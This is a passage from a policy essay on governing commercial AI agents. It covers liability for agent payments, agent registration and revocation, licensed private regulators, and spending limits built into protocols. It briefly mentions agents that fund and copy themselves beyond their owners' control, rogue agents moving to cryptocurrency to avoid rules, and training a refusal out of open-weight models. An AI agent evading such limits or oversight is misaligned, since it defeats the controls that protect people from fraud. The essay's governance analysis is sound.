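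| Her agent spends $90 instead of $60 | The payment arguably counts as authorised, because the agent appeared to act for her | The law presumes that she authorised it, because she gave the agent her payment details |
| The gloves never arrive | She can dispute the charge | She has no equivalent right under the same federal rules, though the network's own rules may help |

The law therefore protects the carer better against a thief than against her own agent, though in practice she may be better protected than the middle row shows. Suresh writes that banks tend to side with the cardholder when nobody has a signed record of the instruction, so the shop may lose the money. Worldpay processes payments for merchants and argues on their behalf, but its complaint is consistent with the law, because banks and networks can be more generous than the law requires.

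When fraud involves a properly verified agent, the bank that issued the card generally bears the loss. Nobody has settled who pays when an agent misunderstands its instructions, and the merchant, the bank and the company that runs the agent could each plausibly be responsible. The law firm FBT Gibbons expects private payment rules to decide how such transactions are classified and disputed long before courts or legislatures do.

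A card network meets some of Ostrom's conditions much better than the open web does. It has clear membership, can monitor payments and has a procedure for disputes. However, its users have little say in the rules, and the dispute procedure protects them only when a payment is large enough to be worth disputing. Mastercard has introduced a service that it promises will quickly and securely settle continuous payments between agents, some worth only fractions of a cent. Nobody will dispute a payment that small, so a fraudster could take a tiny amount from each of a million agents. For such payments, automatic limits and refunds would have to replace individual complaints.

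### A limited role for governments

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects private companies to build most of what agents need. Customers want agents that they can control and that can deal with other agents, so companies can make money by providing both. Chan finds only one gap that clearly requires government help. For an agent to present an official identity document, the government has to let others check that the document is genuine. The hospital group's agent could then prove which registered organisation it represents, and the government would partly fill the role of the trusted issuer that agents lack.

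Otherwise, Chan recommends that public agencies monitor whether private infrastructure is secure, treats all agents fairly and works with rival systems, and that they intervene only if it falls short. This fits easily with polycentric governance, since the agencies would check the centres without replacing them. An agency could, for instance, expose a lax registry by publishing fraud figures.

The case for doing more is stronger for failures that spread across many companies. Few customers choose an agent because it is less likely to contribute to a market panic, so companies have little reason to compete on this. Chan's own precedents also suggest that waiting for evidence can be harmful. US regulators standardised circuit breakers after the 1987 stock market crash, and the US created a council to watch for risks across the financial system only after the 2008 crisis. Chan is cautious because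 governments may lack the technical skill to build such systems, and people may avoid government-built ones for fear of surveillance.

### Registration as an off-switch

Hadfield wants the law to do more. Companies must register so that anyone with a claim against them knows where to send legal papers, and Hadfield proposes the same for autonomous agents. Registration could link each agent to a person or company that answers for it. Anyone dealing with an agent would be legally required to check that its registration is valid, much as employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. If an agent broke the rules, the authorities could revoke its registration, and nobody could then lawfully trade with it.

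The duty to check makes revocation effective. Suppose a revoked agent approaches 20 sellers, and each has a 10% chance of not checking. The agent then has an 88% chance of finding at least one that will deal with it. If the threat of fines reduced each seller's chance of not checking to 1%, the agent's chance would fall to 18%. The later proposal by Hadfield and colleagues needs no new law and could start sooner, but it makes checks optional, which loses much of this effect.

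Some owners would still leave their agents unregistered. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Werbach that would give them a reason to register. Basic registration would assign an agent an identifier. A higher level would offer legal protections in return for recording the agent's purpose, access to data, degree of autonomy and responsible deployer. These protections might attract businesses that worry about lawsuits, but they would do little to attract fraudsters, so other people would have to use their own checks to keep fraudsters out.

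Governments could eventually let agents own property and be sued in their own names, as companies can. Argentina's congress is considering a bill that would allow this. Hadfield and colleagues warn that owners might use it to escape liability. A fraudster could register an agent with an empty bank account, let it sign the contracts and leave the victims with only the agent to sue. Hadfield suggests that such agents would need assets or insurance.

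Registration can coexist with polycentric governance as long as it sets only minimum requirements. A national register could establish who owns an agent, while private registries compete to report how well it behaves. Registers in different countries would be independent authorities, and each country would have to decide whether to accept the others' entries. Registration would conflict with polycentric governance if an entry in one government's register became the only credential that anyone accepted, because whoever ran that register could then exclude an agent from most of the market.

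### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a system in which private regulators compete but the government decides what level of safety is acceptable. The government sets a required result, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. It then licenses private regulators, which work out how to achieve that result, and requires companies to buy the services of one of them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the AI companies that such a system might cover.

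For glove sellers, the target might be no more than one fraud per 1,000 orders. One regulator could inspect warehouses and another could hold buyers' money until delivery. The two would compete on price and convenience, but either could lose its licence if its sellers exceeded the limit. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, states that regulators do not compete on how far they achieve public goals, which directly addresses the problem of operators shopping for lax standards.

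Having several regulators works only if the government can measure each one's results. If the sellers under one regulator had filled 1,000 orders, an auditor could not reliably tell a true rate of one fraud per 1,000 orders from a rate of two. With 10,000 orders, the expected numbers of frauds would be 10 and 20, a difference the auditor would usually notice. Population-scale failures are much harder to measure. They may be rare, and when customers of five regulators all join the same rush to buy gloves, it is unclear which regulator has failed.

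This proposal comes closest to a polycentric system with oversight. Regulators could obtain licences in several countries, and governments could agree to recognise each other's tests. It also addresses a weakness of purely voluntary standards, which leave engineers and companies to decide how much fraud or risk the public should accept.

### Constraints built into protocols

All these plans assume that someone can find the person responsible for an agent and that this person can still control it. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argue that either assumption can fail. They cite agents in a project called Spore.fun that issue their own digital tokens, pay for their own computing power and create new agents. They also cite Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison.

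Hu and Rong therefore want to build limits into the systems that agents use. A car that cannot exceed 100 kilometres an hour stays within that limit whether or not its driver is willing to obey the law or fears a fine. A payment protocol could similarly cap the money it releases to any new agent at 1,000 dollars a day, whoever owned the agent. *AgentCity* (2026) applies the idea to a whole economy of agents with different owners, using smart contracts as laws.

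Such limits are as exposed to Sybil attacks as the hospital group's spending limit for each new seller. A mistake in a built-in limit is also harder to correct than one in a written rule, because a program does not make exceptions for a hospital that urgently needs gloves. Someone also has to set the limit, and Hu and Rong place four conditions on the power to do so: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. In the glove example, the people affected would need some way to authorise, inspect and challenge the limit, and nobody could be allowed to use it to control others arbitrarily.

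Built-in limits fit well with polycentric governance as long as agents can choose between protocols, but agents can also use that choice to avoid the limits. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict rules for ordinary payments could push rogue agents towards cryptocurrencies, where transactions are hard to reverse and nobody has to prove who they are. They suggest that AI companies train their models to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly asks for it. This could work for an agent that uses a commercial model, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusal away.
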